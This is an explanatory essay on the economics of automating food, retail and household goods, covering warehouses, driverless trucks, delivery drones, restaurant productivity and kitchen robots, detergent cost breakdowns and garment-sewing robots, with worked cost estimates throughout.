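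Amazon plans to copy its Shreveport design in about 40 facilities by the end of 2027, according to a Times report quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Amazon's robot army*. Executives told the board in 2024 that they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the US workforce. If they succeed, products sold per American employee will grow by about 8 per cent a year, which is very different from the recent record of American warehousing as a whole.

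New robotic warehouses still employ many people. *Inside Amazon's $536M Robotic Warehouse Where Humans Still Run the Show* (Ofonagoro, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned building in Australia with more than 1,000 workers. If half of its $536 million cost went on robots that lasted ten years, they would cost about $27 million a year. If the robots saved 30 cents an item before counting their own cost, the warehouse would have to ship about 245,000 items every day to cover that. Amazon can plausibly get orders for that many items in a large city, but most retailers can't.

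### Automated grocery warehouses

Low volume is a serious problem for automated grocery warehouses, which also need refrigeration and have to handle everything from eggs to watermelons. For example, equipment that costs $10 million a year might handle up to two million orders and let each worker pick 250 items an hour instead of 100. The labour for a 40-item order would then cost $4 instead of $10, but the warehouse would need about 1.7 million orders a year for that saving to cover the cost of the equipment.

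| Orders per year | Equipment cost per order | Labour cost per order | Total | Saving compared with picking by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $5.00 | $4.00 | $9.00 | $1.00 |
| 1.67 million | $6.00 | $4.00 | $10.00 | None |
| 1 million | $10.00 | $4.00 | $14.00 | Loses $4.00 |

The machines make pickers two and a half times as productive, but the warehouse loses money unless it runs at more than 83 per cent of capacity. Even at full capacity, automation saves only $1 an order, while delivery costs $11.67.

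In November 2025 the American supermarket chain Kroger announced that it would close three of the automated warehouses it had built with the British company Ocado, and that it expected charges of about $2.6 billion. It planned to fill more online orders from its shops, which are closer to customers and already stocked. Ocado has sold groceries from automated warehouses in Britain since 2002. Many of its customers live in and around London, which probably helps because a van can reach more of them in an hour there. Automated warehouses can therefore work, but a company takes a large risk if it builds one before it has enough customers.

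### Driverless trucks

Long-distance trucking has taken much longer to automate than investors expected, even though it should be easier than delivery to the door, because a truck spends most of its time on the same few highways. Start-ups such as Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down, and Waymo and Uber both abandoned their trucking projects (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). A heavy truck needs a long distance to stop, and one that breaks down can block several lanes. Drivers must then put out flares or warning triangles, which a truck with no driver can't do.

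The Pittsburgh company Aurora began driverless commercial runs in Texas in spring 2025. It was operating five trucks that October, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). By June 2026, its trucks had driven 440,000 miles and its network had grown to ten routes. Aurora (2026) says its system has not caused any collisions. This record is encouraging but too short to show how safe the trucks are, since human truck drivers typically go tens of millions of miles between fatal crashes.

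Aurora's business was still tiny in the summer of 2026. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that the company had 25 trucks in operation in late July and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year. It took in $2 million in the second quarter and lost $270 million. Some of the trucks also carried an observer, because Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, had asked Aurora a couple of weeks after the launch to put observers back in the cabs. Aurora's newer trucks, built by another manufacturer, run with nobody inside.

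A driverless truck could save money because it has no driver to pay and doesn't have to stop when a driver reaches the legal limit on hours. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reports a new run of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso. US rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours before taking a 10-hour break, and at 55 miles an hour the run takes nearly all of that time. At that speed, a driverless truck on the road for 20 hours a day would cover 1,100 miles. But even if each truck did the work of two or three drivers, 200 trucks would replace at most 600 people in an industry with 884,000 workers.

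A 20-hour day may also be optimistic for now. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, at more than $2 a mile for a full haulage service. That is at most 200,000 miles per truck a year, or about 550 a day. Running the trucks harder would also wear them out sooner. Aurora designed its latest hardware to last a million miles, or about two and a half years at 1,100 miles a day.

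Freight customers may not get much of the saving at first. From 2027, Aurora plans to move customers towards buying their own trucks and paying at least 85 cents a mile for the driving system. Suppose a human driver accounts for $1 of the $2 a mile in the pasta example. The customer would then save at most 15 cents a mile, or $150 on a 1,000-mile trip, which is less than half a cent for each of the 40,000 packets of pasta. Even a free driving system would save only 2.5 cents a packet.

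Competition could lower the price of the driving system. Kodiak, which already runs driverless trucks that carry sand for the oil industry, plans to launch them on highways by the end of 2026. In September it had completed 93 per cent of its safety case, the documented argument that the trucks are safe enough (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). Later that month its chief executive, Don Burnette, told Fox Business that he was still aiming for the end of the year (Hays, *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks*, 2026).

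Rules on self-driving trucks are also loosening, despite union opposition. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits in August to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

### Delivery robots and drones

A self-driving van wouldn't reduce the cost of delivering a parcel much if a person still had to carry it to the door. In the 20-stop example, driving takes only one of the three minutes per stop. If the courier could use half of that minute to get the next parcel ready, the van could make 24 stops an hour and the cost per parcel would fall from $1.75 to $1.46, not counting the cost of the self-driving system.

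Small robots and drones remove the courier, but most carry one order at a time, so their labour cost depends on how many machines one person can supervise. Suppose each drone makes three deliveries an hour and a supervisor earns $25 an hour. If the supervisor watches ten drones, supervision costs 83 cents a delivery, less than the $1.25 of driver's pay in a van making 20 stops an hour. If each drone needs its own supervisor, supervision costs $8.33 a delivery. Someone also has to load each drone, and the drones, batteries and landing sites all cost money.

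These machines are already in commercial use, mostly for light orders over short distances. Starship, whose six-wheeled robots drive along pavements, said in October 2025 that they had made more than nine million deliveries in total. American carriers handle more than 20 billion parcels a year, or roughly nine million every four hours. Staff load the robots, customers come outside to unload them, and remote operators help when one gets stuck. Amazon's delivery drones can carry up to five pounds, enough for toothpaste or pasta but much less than a week's groceries.

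A drone may already be a sensible choice for an urgent small order, since the alternative is often a person driving a car with one bag in it. Drones compete less well with a full van on a busy street, where the next customer is 30 metres away.

### What reaches the shelf price

Automation would save only a modest amount on the supermarket pasta. A driverless truck at Aurora's planned price would save 0.4 cents a packet, halving the warehouse labour would save 0.7 cents, and self-checkout would save up to 3 cents. If the shop passed on all of these savings, the $2 packet would cost about $1.96. This example assumes that people still stock the shelves, which costs another 4 cents a packet and involves handling thousands of different products in a shop full of customers.

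Automation could cut the cost of home delivery by much more, because there is more labour to replace. But a retailer may use the saving to offer faster delivery or a lower minimum order, which would benefit customers without lowering prices.

Retailers seem to have kept labour costs down very well for some goods and less well for food. US consumer prices rose by about 2.8 per cent a year between 1987 and 2025. Across all retailing, the labour cost of selling a given amount of goods rose by 0.1 per cent a year, so it fell by more than half relative to consumer prices. In grocery stores it rose by 2.7 per cent a year, roughly in line with consumer prices. Couriers' labour cost per unit of output nearly tripled relative to consumer prices, although the doubts about measured output apply here too.

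Figures for grocery stores leave out much of the food Americans buy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts supercentres and warehouse clubs, such as Walmart's largest shops and Costco, under "other general merchandise stores", a category that excludes department stores. Output per hour in that category has grown by 5 per cent a year since 1987, and unit labour cost has fallen by 1.3 per cent a year, even before adjusting for inflation. Part of the gain comes from selling televisions and clothes as well as food. But these shops also save labour without robots, for example by putting whole pallets on the shop floor and leaving customers to lift out a case.

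## Cooking in restaurants and at home

Cooking is probably the clearest case of the cost disease in food. American restaurants produce only slightly more per hour of work than they did in the 1980s, but their wages have to keep up with those of other employers. Meatpackers once cut costs by moving production into a few huge plants. Restaurants can't centralize cooking nearly as much, because somebody has to finish a hot meal near the customer, just before they eat it.

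### The work in a restaurant meal

Suppose a sit-down meal takes 30 minutes of staff time per diner. The minutes in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Minutes | What software has changed | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering and payment | 4 | Apps and screens can take the order and the money | Answer questions, deal with special requests |
| Preparation | 7 | Sales forecasts show how much to prepare | Wash, peel, chop and portion |
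| Cooking | 6 | Some ovens and fryers control their own time and temperature | Load, stir, turn and taste |
| Assembly | 2 | Screens list each order, and machines fill bowls at a few chains | Put the food on plates |
| Serving | 5 | Very little | Carry plates and look after tables |
| Clearing and washing | 6 | Very little | Clear tables, load dishwashers, scrub pans and floors |

Ordering is the only step that software can do almost entirely by itself. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, the food services industry adds 65.8 cents of each dollar Americans spend on food away from home, and 44.2 cents of that goes to its workers. If those 44.2 cents are spread evenly over the 30 minutes, ordering costs 5.9 cents. A restaurant that paid nothing for taking orders could therefore cut its prices by about 6 per cent, as long as it also cut the staff hours.

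Halving the time for preparation and cooking would save more, about 9.6 cents, but that would take machines that can handle food.

### Restaurants and software publishers since 1987

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the same measures for restaurants and software publishers, so one of the slowest industries can be compared with one of the fastest.

| 1987–2025 | Restaurants | Software publishers |
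|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, yearly change | +0.6% | +9.7% |
| Hourly pay and benefits, yearly change | +3.9% | +5.1% |
| Unit labour cost, yearly change | +3.3% | −4.2% |
| Output per hour in 2025, if 1987 is 1 | 1.26 | 34 |
| Hourly pay and benefits in 2025, if 1987 is 1 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Labour cost in 2025 of what cost $1 of labour in 1987 | $3.43 | $0.20 |

Subtracting the growth rates works for restaurants, where 3.9 minus 0.6 is 3.3, but it is accurate only when the rates are small. For software publishers it gives −4.6 instead of −4.2. Dividing 1.051 by 1.097 gives the exact figure of 0.958, a fall of 4.2 per cent.

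For the same amount of output, the cost of restaurant labour has risen about 17-fold relative to software labour. Productivity alone would have made the rise 27-fold, but faster pay growth for software workers offset part of it. The bottom row would look much the same if restaurant workers' pay had grown unusually slowly or quickly. If it had grown by 3 per cent a year instead of 3.9, for example, the $3.43 would be about $2.45, still 12 times the software figure.

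The comparison with software is partly unfair to restaurants, because a publisher can sell another million copies of a program without writing it again, so its output per hour rises whenever its market grows. Restaurants sell about 2.2 times as much as in 1987, after adjusting for prices, but use about 76 per cent more hours of work to do it. More varied menus may be one reason their productivity has grown slowly, because they complicate preparation, as GBH (2025) suggests of fast food.

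The change is much smaller relative to the average product. Restaurants' unit labour cost rose by only about 20 per cent relative to consumer prices over the same 38 years. If restaurants' other costs had kept pace with consumer prices, this would have made a meal about 8 per cent more expensive relative to other goods. The average product is a much easier benchmark than software because it also includes many services whose productivity grows slowly, such as haircuts and nursing.

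### Takeaway and the productivity surge

Restaurant productivity seemed to jump during the Covid-19 pandemic. Goolsbee, Syverson and colleagues (2025) found in *The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants* that price-adjusted sales per employee had no clear trend between 1992 and 2019, then settled about 15 per cent higher. To find out why, they used mobile phone records from more than 100,000 fast-food outlets, cafés and similar places, counting any phone that stayed for more than four hours as an employee's.

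The share of visits that lasted ten minutes or less rose from about half to more than 60 per cent, which suggests that more customers were collecting takeaway meals. Productivity rose most at the restaurants where short visits increased most. Applied to the whole sample, that relationship implies a productivity gain of 11 per cent. The implied gain was 22 per cent at McDonald's, but only 4 per cent at Domino's and 2 per cent at Pizza Hut. The two pizza chains already sold mostly takeaway and delivery, so their smaller gains make takeaway a more convincing explanation. The relationship is still only a correlation, since a restaurant that got faster for some other reason would also have shorter visits.

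A revision has since removed most of the surge from the official figures. FRED's *Labor Productivity for Accommodation and Food Services* (2026), which copies the official series from before the revision, shows restaurants' output per hour rising by 17.8 per cent between 2019 and 2024. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics added data from the 2022 Economic Census, a much fuller count of businesses' sales. The new growth rates imply a rise of only about 4 per cent over those five years. For full-service restaurants, which have table service, the rise fell from 26 per cent in FRED to about 5 per cent.

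The phone records don't depend on official sales figures, so the revision doesn't refute what they show about takeaway. But they cover branches of large chains, which closed less often than other restaurants, and those branches may have improved more than the rest of the industry.

In 2025, productivity rose by 4.5 per cent in full-service restaurants, which increased their output by 3.9 per cent with 0.6 per cent fewer hours of work. Productivity fell by 1.1 per cent in limited-service restaurants, where customers pay before they eat, because hours rose by 1.1 per cent while output did not grow.

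Weak demand probably explains much of the fall at limited-service restaurants. A quiet burger outlet still needs most of its staff, so extra branches or longer opening hours add staff hours even when sales don't grow.

Full-service restaurants may still be gaining from takeaway, which most of them started selling later. In the 30-minute example, a takeaway order placed online needs no waiter and much less washing-up, so it might take 18 minutes of staff time. If takeaway rose from 10 to 20 per cent of meals, and sold for the same price as meals eaten in, the average meal would need 27.6 minutes instead of 28.8. Productivity would rise by 4.3 per cent without anyone cooking faster. A shift that large is unlikely in a single year, though, so takeaway can't be the whole explanation.

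Because the revision was so large, one year's figures are weak evidence. Between 2019 and 2025, productivity grew by 1.6 per cent a year at full-service restaurants and 0.5 per cent at limited-service ones, while hourly pay across all restaurants grew by 5.6 per cent a year.

### Kitchen robots

Several companies have tried to automate the kitchen, with poor early results. Zume, a Californian company whose machines spread sauce and loaded pizzas into ovens, raised $375 million from the Japanese investor SoftBank in 2018. It stopped making pizza in 2020 and shut down in 2023. Creator opened a restaurant in San Francisco in 2018 where a single machine ground the meat, cooked it and assembled a $6 burger, but the restaurant has since closed.

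Despite these failures, machines can make pizza, and frozen-pizza factories use them to make millions, but the cost of a machine is much harder to recover from sales in one neighbourhood.

Miso Robotics chose a narrower job and rented restaurants a robot arm that works the fryer. In the early 2020s it charged around $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year. If a fry cook costs $20 an hour, the arm has to save 1,800 hours of labor a year, or about five hours a day, for the restaurant to break even.

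The salad chain Sweetgreen uses a machine called the Infinite Kitchen, which drops ingredients into bowls as they move along a conveyor belt. People add herbs and avocado at the end, according to Nation's Restaurant News. The machine adds $450,000 to $500,000 to the cost of a new restaurant, according to Restaurant Dive, and costs more to fit into an existing one. QSR Magazine reports that Sweetgreen's first automated restaurant hired a third fewer people than a comparable new one.

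Fortune (2024) reports that Sweetgreen's automated restaurants had a profit margin of 28 per cent in early 2024, 10 percentage points above the chain's average. But automation doesn't explain the whole difference, because there were only a handful of these restaurants, all in suburbs, and customers at the first two spent over 10 per cent more per order than customers at nearby restaurants. In late 2025 Sweetgreen made a fairer comparison with restaurants of similar age and sales. Restaurant Dive reports that the machine saved about 7 per cent of sales on labour and nearly 1 per cent on ingredients.

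The average Sweetgreen restaurant sells about $2.5 million of food a year, according to Sweetgreen (2026), so a saving of 8 per cent is worth about $200,000 a year. The machine therefore pays for itself in roughly two and a half years, excluding maintenance costs. Labour costs the chain 29 per cent of its revenue, so the machine removes about a quarter of the labour in a restaurant. People still do the rest, including chopping vegetables, cooking chicken and cleaning up.

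The expected return on the investment looks good, but only 35 of Sweetgreen's 287 restaurants had the machine in June 2026. When the trials began, its chief executive, Jonathan Neman, expected to automate every restaurant within five years and suggested that some of the savings could help moderate prices, according to QSR Magazine.

Sweetgreen's savings at 35 restaurants are worth only about 1 per cent of the chain's total sales, and other problems have cost it more. Fast Casual's *Sweetgreen sales slip again in Q3, October comps turn positive* (2026) reports that the profit margin across all its restaurants fell from 13.1 to 10.4 per cent in a year, mostly because of lower sales and higher labour costs. Slightly higher menu prices added 0.6 per cent to sales at existing restaurants. So there is no sign yet that customers have received any of the savings, although prices might have risen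 more without them.

Losses also pushed Sweetgreen to sell Wonder the division that makes the machine. Wonder sells food from several restaurant brands out of each of its kitchens. PYMNTS's *Wonder’s Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026) gives the price as $186.4 million and compares the machine's 500 bowls an hour with 30 to 45 for a worker.

That speed has limited value because the average Sweetgreen restaurant, at $15 a bowl, sells about 460 bowls a day, which the machine could make in less than an hour. A worker who costs $25 an hour and makes 30 to 45 bowls in that time adds between 56 and 83 cents to the cost of each one. Replacing busy workers with a free machine could therefore cut the price of a bowl by only about 4 to 6 per cent, plus whatever the restaurant now pays workers for time spent waiting for orders.

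Wonder has responded by sending more kinds of food through the same machine. Fast Casual's *Wonder debuts automated bowl-assembly system, plans Northeast and Texas expansion* (2026) describes a new version in Manhattan that dispenses 68 ingredients for six restaurant brands and has an order ready in under three minutes on average. Staff add the final touches. Wonder reports that the system was available an impressive 99.99 per cent of the time, but this figure comes from a single kitchen. The company plans to install the machine in tens of locations in 2027 and says the efficiency should support lower prices, but it has not reported any price cuts.

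### Ready meals and central kitchens

Customers can avoid paying for much of a restaurant's labour by buying food that a factory has already cooked. Suppose a restaurant cook who costs $25 an hour spends 30 minutes making sauce for 20 portions, so the labour costs 62.5 cents a portion. If a factory worker on the same pay spends an hour looking after a kettle that holds 1,000 portions, the labour costs 2.5 cents a portion. The factory also has to pay for packaging, refrigeration and transport, but it can make sauce for a whole region and keep its equipment running all day.

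Putting the food into trays has been harder to automate, because factories switch between many recipes and every ingredient behaves differently. This seems to be changing. PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) reports that AI-guided arms from the San Francisco company Chef Robotics have handled more than 120 million servings. Café Spice, one of its customers, doubled or tripled the output of each line and cut excess food in trays by 67 per cent. Another customer, Amy's Kitchen, reported a 17 per cent gain in labour productivity.

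The Amy's Kitchen figure is more useful for judging costs, because a line can double its output by adding workers or running faster equipment elsewhere. A 17 per cent gain means each meal needs about 14.5 per cent less labour. If plant labour makes up a fifth of a ready meal's price, which is a guess, the meal could become about 3 per cent cheaper, before counting rent for the robots.

Many restaurant chains also move preparation into factories, buying vegetables ready chopped or having a central kitchen cook their sauces and soups, so staff in each branch only heat and assemble the food. This can raise a restaurant's measured productivity even if nobody anywhere works faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides an industry's output by the hours its own staff work, without subtracting the ingredients it buys, so an hour of chopping disappears from the restaurant figures when it moves to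 a supplier. Some of the 0.6 per cent yearly growth probably came from this shift, in which case productivity in cooking itself would have grown even more slowly.

### Customers and unpaid work

Restaurants can also hand work to their customers, as supermarkets do with self-checkout. Digital orders made up 66.1 per cent of Sweetgreen's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Chad Syverson, one of the economists behind the phone study, says in Chicago Booth Review's *How Takeout and Delivery Boost Productivity* (2025) that the time customers spend on a takeaway meal at home should, in principle, count alongside the restaurant's hours, because customers carry the food and wash the dishes.

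Cooking at home takes this much further, since the household does nearly all the work after the shop. Consumer price statistics record what the household pays for groceries and leave out the time. The full cost of a home-cooked meal is:

full cost = groceries and energy + hours of work × value of an hour

Whether cooking at home is cheaper than a takeaway depends on how much people value their time and how many are eating. The last column of the table shows how much an hour has to be worth before the takeaway is cheaper, assuming it takes 15 minutes to collect.

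| People eating | Groceries and energy | Time to shop, cook and wash up | Price of takeaway | Break-even value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 50 minutes | $18 | $22 |
| 2 | $10 | 60 minutes | $36 | $35 |
| 4 | $20 | 75 minutes | $72 | $52 |

Cooking for four takes far less than four times as long as cooking for one, so a family gets some of the economy of scale that a factory gets from cooking in a large kettle. It might make sense for someone who earns $25 an hour to buy dinner if they live alone, but to cook it if they have children to feed.

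Cooking at home avoids restaurant prices but not really the cost disease. Suppose the couple in the table value their time at $20 an hour and all wages, including their own, rise by 10 per cent. Restaurant labour becomes more expensive, but so does the hour they spend in the kitchen. Based on labour's shares of the food dollar, the full cost of the takeaway, including collection, rises by about 6 per cent, while that of the home-cooked meal rises by about 8 per cent, even though their grocery bill goes up by only 47 cents.

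This calculation treats an hour of cooking as an hour of lost pay, which is often wrong. Many employees can't choose to work an extra hour, and many people enjoy cooking. Groceries are the only cost for someone who would happily cook for nothing.

Americans spend about four times as many hours on unpaid kitchen work as food service workers spend on the job. The American Time Use Survey, in which people account for everything they did in one day, suggests that Americans aged 15 and over average roughly 40 minutes a day preparing food and clearing up. Across about 280 million people, that is some 68 billion hours a year. The country's 12.5 million food service workers average about 25 hours a week, or roughly 16 billion hours a year in total. At $15 an hour, the unpaid work would be worth about $1 trillion a year, more than the $901 billion that Americans spent on domestically produced groceries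 in 2024.

Time diaries show that American women who cooked spent nearly two hours a day on it in the mid-1960s and little more than an hour by the late 2000s. Men cooked more, but not enough to make up the difference. Microwaves and dishwashers saved time, and families also bought more food that somebody else had cooked. A household that switches from raw ingredients to ready meals may spend more on food but save enough time to be better off overall. Price statistics can't measure that gain, or the loss when a family starts cooking because restaurants have become too expensive.

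### Service as part of the meal

Diners are arguably paying for much of this labour, just as Baumol's concert audiences pay for the playing, so it isn't a cost to eliminate. In *The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants*, a short post about the study of the same name, the economist Tyler Cowen calls takeaway a "quality degradation". On this view, a restaurant that serves more meals per worker by getting rid of its waiters is selling something worse, and the productivity figures don't reflect the difference.

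The objection is right about some meals. Full-service restaurants employ 5.4 million Americans, almost as many as the 5.7 million in limited-service places, so many people evidently still want table service. If a waiter goes from serving four tables to serving six, measured productivity rises, but the diners wait longer for the bill.

But customers' behaviour since the pandemic suggests that they often don't want the service. The share of short visits stayed high after dining rooms reopened. Goolsbee and colleagues regard the gain as real because takeaway gave restaurants additional customers they could serve with much the same staff.

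The objection also applies to only part of the work. In the 30-minute example, ordering and serving take nine minutes. Some diners will pay extra to watch a sushi chef, but hardly anyone will pay extra to have a person peel the potatoes or scrub the pans. Productivity in those jobs grows slowly for the same reasons as in a chicken plant.

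## Household products made in factories

Factories make some household products with almost no manual work, but people still sew others piece by piece. Factory workers' pay is probably only about 3 per cent of the shop price of a bottle of detergent, so automating the remaining work would hardly make it cheaper. Sewing a shirt takes much more labour, but clothing companies have cut their labour costs mainly by moving the work to countries with lower wages.

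### Liquids, steel and cloth

Detergent production is easy to automate because pumps can move the liquid through pipes to a machine that fills identical bottles. Toilet paper production is also easy to automate, since a mill makes paper in one continuous sheet that other machines wind and cut into rolls. Workers in both kinds of factory mostly load materials, clear jams and make repairs.

A washing machine has many parts, but most are rigid, so machines can stamp and weld them much as they do car bodies. People still fit many of the hoses, wires and door seals, because these bend.

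Machines spin yarn and weave fabric with very little human help, but Hackaday's *Filling the Automation Gap in Garment Manufacturing* (2016) points out that automation ends abruptly after that. Cloth wrinkles, slides and stretches, and the top piece in a stack often sticks to the one below, so a person has to pick up each piece, smooth it, line it up and guide it under the sewing machine's needle. Upholstery is hard to automate for the same reason, because someone has to pull the fabric over the foam until it lies flat.

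Factories can sometimes automate sewing by holding the cloth rigid. *Robotic Fabric Alignment System for Sewing Using Global Local Weighted ICP* (2026) explains that commercial machines for sewing on pockets often hold the fabric in a rigid frame or template. This works well for thousands of identical pockets, but a new shape needs a new template. Stretchy fabrics are even harder to sew automatically. *Automated Straight-line Sewing of Stretchable Fabrics with Different Lengths* (2026) describes what seems to be the first robotic system that can stretch and join two fabrics of different lengths, even with a straight seam.

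### Productivity since 1987

The table uses the June 2026 release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. All figures are average yearly percentage changes. Converted paper products include toilet paper and cardboard boxes, and the furniture row covers wooden furniture and sofas.

| US industry | Labour productivity, 1987–2025 | Labour productivity, 2019–2025 | Unit labour cost, 1987–2025 | Unit labour cost, 2019–2025 | Output, 2019–2025 | Hours worked, 2019–2025 |
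|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soaps and cleaning products | +0.3 | −5.1 | +2.4 | +8.5 | −4.7 | +0.4 |
| Converted paper products | +0.3 | −2.3 | +2.9 | +6.0 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| Household appliances | +2.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.8 | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Household and institutional furniture | +0.8 | +0.3 | +2.4 | +5.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Cut-and-sew clothing | +0.4 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +3.4 | −5.1 | −6.8 |

Soap factories are far more automated than clothing factories, yet their productivity has grown no faster since 1987. Machines had already taken over much of the work in soap factories before then, so the growth figures exclude those earlier gains.

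Appliances are the closest match to the saucepan in the earlier example. American factories' output of appliances, adjusted for prices, was about the same in 2025 as in 1987, but took about 60 per cent fewer hours of work. The labour cost of a given amount of output rose by about a fifth, while consumer prices nearly tripled. Most of the productivity growth came before 2017. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity index rose from 41 in 1987 to 100 in 2017, or about 3 per cent a year, and has since grown by an average of less than 1 per cent a year.

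Labour costs in clothing rose slowly for a different reason. Hourly pay and benefits grew by only 2.2 per cent a year, less than consumer prices. Clothing manufacturers therefore avoided part of the cost disease, much as meatpackers did in the 1980s.

American clothing output has fallen by about 90 per cent since 1987, so the closure of less productive factories could easily account for the industry's recent productivity growth, even if people and machines are sewing no faster. Suppose one factory makes ten shirts per hour of work and another, with the same number of workers, makes six. If the second one closes, the industry's average rises from eight to ten, a gain of 25 per cent, although nothing has changed in the first factory.

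Estimates for clothing also depend heavily on how economists measure output. Gordon and Ryu (2026), in *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, adjust the official figures with consumer prices and find that productivity in clothing grew by 5.1 per cent a year until 2005 and by 0.9 per cent a year after that. They attribute the early growth to hours worked falling even faster than output.

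### Why productivity fell in soap factories

The official figures imply that productivity in making soap and cleaning products rose by about 1.3 per cent a year from 1987 to 2019, then fell by a total of 27 per cent over the next six years.

Having little labour left to save could explain why productivity grew slowly. If pay is only a few per cent of a company's costs, its engineers will probably look for savings in ingredients or packaging first. But this can't explain why productivity fell.

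Productivity fell mainly because measured output dropped by about a quarter, while hours rose slightly. As in meat plants that are short of cattle, part of the lost productivity may return if output recovers. Paper products show a milder version of the same pattern.

The reason output fell so much is less clear, since Americans are unlikely to have cut their washing by a quarter. Imports may have replaced some domestic production. Errors in measuring prices may also have contributed, as they may have for meat. An earlier version of the Bureau of Labor Statistics series shows productivity falling by 13 per cent in 2022 alone, when prices were rising quickly.

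Unmeasured improvements in quality don't seem to explain the slow growth in productivity. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2026) estimates that leaving them out understates annual growth in total factor productivity by 1.4 percentage points in durable goods such as appliances, but by only 0.3 points in nondurable goods such as soap.

The most recent figures may also change, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated manufacturing output for 2024 and 2025 from its past relationship with other data. A single year can make a big difference. For example, the bureau first reported that appliance productivity rose by 17.2 per cent in 2024.

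### The cost of a bottle of detergent

Company accounts give a rough idea of how little of detergent's price goes to factory workers. Procter & Gamble, which makes Tide and Ariel, reports in its *Form 10-K* (2026) that it had about 104,000 employees in June 2026, 49 per cent of them in manufacturing, and sales of $87.0 billion for the year. That is about $1.7 million in sales for each manufacturing employee. If each one costs the company $70,000 a year, which is a guess, their pay comes to about 4 per cent of sales.

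In the company's fabric and home care division, the cost of making and shipping products was 55 per cent of sales in the first three months of 2026. The table applies these figures to a $12 bottle of detergent, assuming the shop keeps $3 and the manufacturer receives $9.

| Where the $12 goes | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | $2.60 | Guess, within the 55% |
| Packaging | $0.90 | Guess, within the 55% |
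| Transport and warehousing | $0.60 | Guess, within the 55% |
| Energy, equipment and other factory costs | $0.49 | Remainder of the 55% |
| Factory labour | $0.36 | 4% of the manufacturer's $9 |
| Advertising | $0.90 | Assumed to be a tenth of the $9 |
| Offices, research, other selling costs and profit | $3.15 | Remainder of the $9 |
| Shop | $3.00 | Assumption |

Halving factory labour would save 18 cents, or 1.5 per cent of the price. A 10 per cent rise in ingredient costs would add 26 cents, more than cancelling that saving. Even if pay is double the guess, factory labour is only 6 per cent of the price.

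The price of a bottle of detergent also covers work done outside the factory. Procter & Gamble buys almost all its raw and packaging materials from other companies, whose prices include their own workers' pay, and people drive the trucks and stock the shelves. Automating the detergent factory would not reduce any of those costs.

Advertising and profit offer much more room for savings than automation does. Procter & Gamble's *Quarterly Report 10-Q* (2026) shows that operating profit was 25 per cent of the whole company's sales in the second half of 2025. McBride, which makes supermarkets' own-brand cleaning products, made 6.6 per cent over the same months, according to its *Interim results for the six months ended 31 December 2025* (2026). The comparison is rough because the two companies sell different ranges. Still, switching to an own-brand detergent may save a shopper more than automation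 could.

Own-brand detergent is still exposed to rising costs. Quartr's *McBride (MCB) Trading update summary* reports that the company raised its prices in 2026 because its inputs cost more.

### Robots that sew

Robots could save much more in clothing, but the companies developing them have often missed their targets. Robotics and Automation News (2017) reported that SoftWear Automation, an Atlanta company, would ship its first fully automated T-shirt line within two years. SoftWear's chief executive, Palaniswamy Rajan, said in Engineering Matters' *T-shirt making robotics to disrupt $1.5 trillion industry* (2021) that he wanted to make a billion T-shirts a year in the United States. The factory stalled, and Rajan told The Business of Fashion that knitted fabrics had caused technical problems. A T-shirt has a simple shape, but its fabric stretches and varies from one material to the next.

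SoftWear raised another $20 million in 2025, according to *The return of the Sewbot!* (Wilson, 2025). Baraniuk reports in *Robo-top* that Rajan now promises a third generation of robots that will make T-shirts as cheaply as they can be imported, but he would not discuss the technology. People still make almost all the world's clothes by hand.

Some companies avoid the problem by changing the cloth or the seam. CreateMe, in California, glues pieces of fabric together and already makes women's underwear this way. Sewbo temporarily stiffens the cloth so that a robot can handle it more like cardboard.

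In *A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation* (2026), Narayanan, Ajith and colleagues tested Sewbo's method on denim shorts in a working factory. Denim suited the method because manufacturers already wash it, which removes the stiffener. The robot took three minutes to prepare and attach a back pocket and six minutes to sew the main seams, and succeeded in 90 per cent of trials at each task. The team thought the method could handle about 32 per cent of the operations needed to make the shorts. Changes in humidity made some pieces curl, so the team had to add cameras to correct the robot as it sewed.

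The strongest evidence of progress comes from China. Aitu, part of the sewing machine maker Jack Technology, launched a sewing robot called Aini in October 2026 for 308,000 yuan (about $43,000). *被“00后”抛弃的流水线，正在押注机器人* (易, 2026) reports the company's claim that a shirt line with seven of these robots needs 12 workers instead of 40.

The robots probably account for only some of the 28 missing workers. In another factory, Aini's output ranged from 40 to 96 per cent of a person's, depending on the task. At those speeds, seven robots running 20 hours a day would do the work of about 7 to 17 people on eight-hour shifts. The line also has automatic cutting and delivery, which may explain much of the rest.

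Aini performed better at its launch than it does in daily use. 中华网's *艾图科技发布艾妮机器人与产线王，服装智造迈入具身AI量产时代* (2026) reports that in a contest at the launch, the robot finished 25 polo shirt plackets (the buttoned strips below the collar) while an experienced worker finished 18. But a manager at a Ningbo clothing company that uses six of the robots put their efficiency at 50 to 70 per cent of a person's, according to Zhejiang Online's *巧手机器人齐上阵 智能缝制提质增效* (2026). An Aitu executive told Zhejiang Online in August that the previous year's version had managed only 18 to 19 per cent, so this is still a big improvement.

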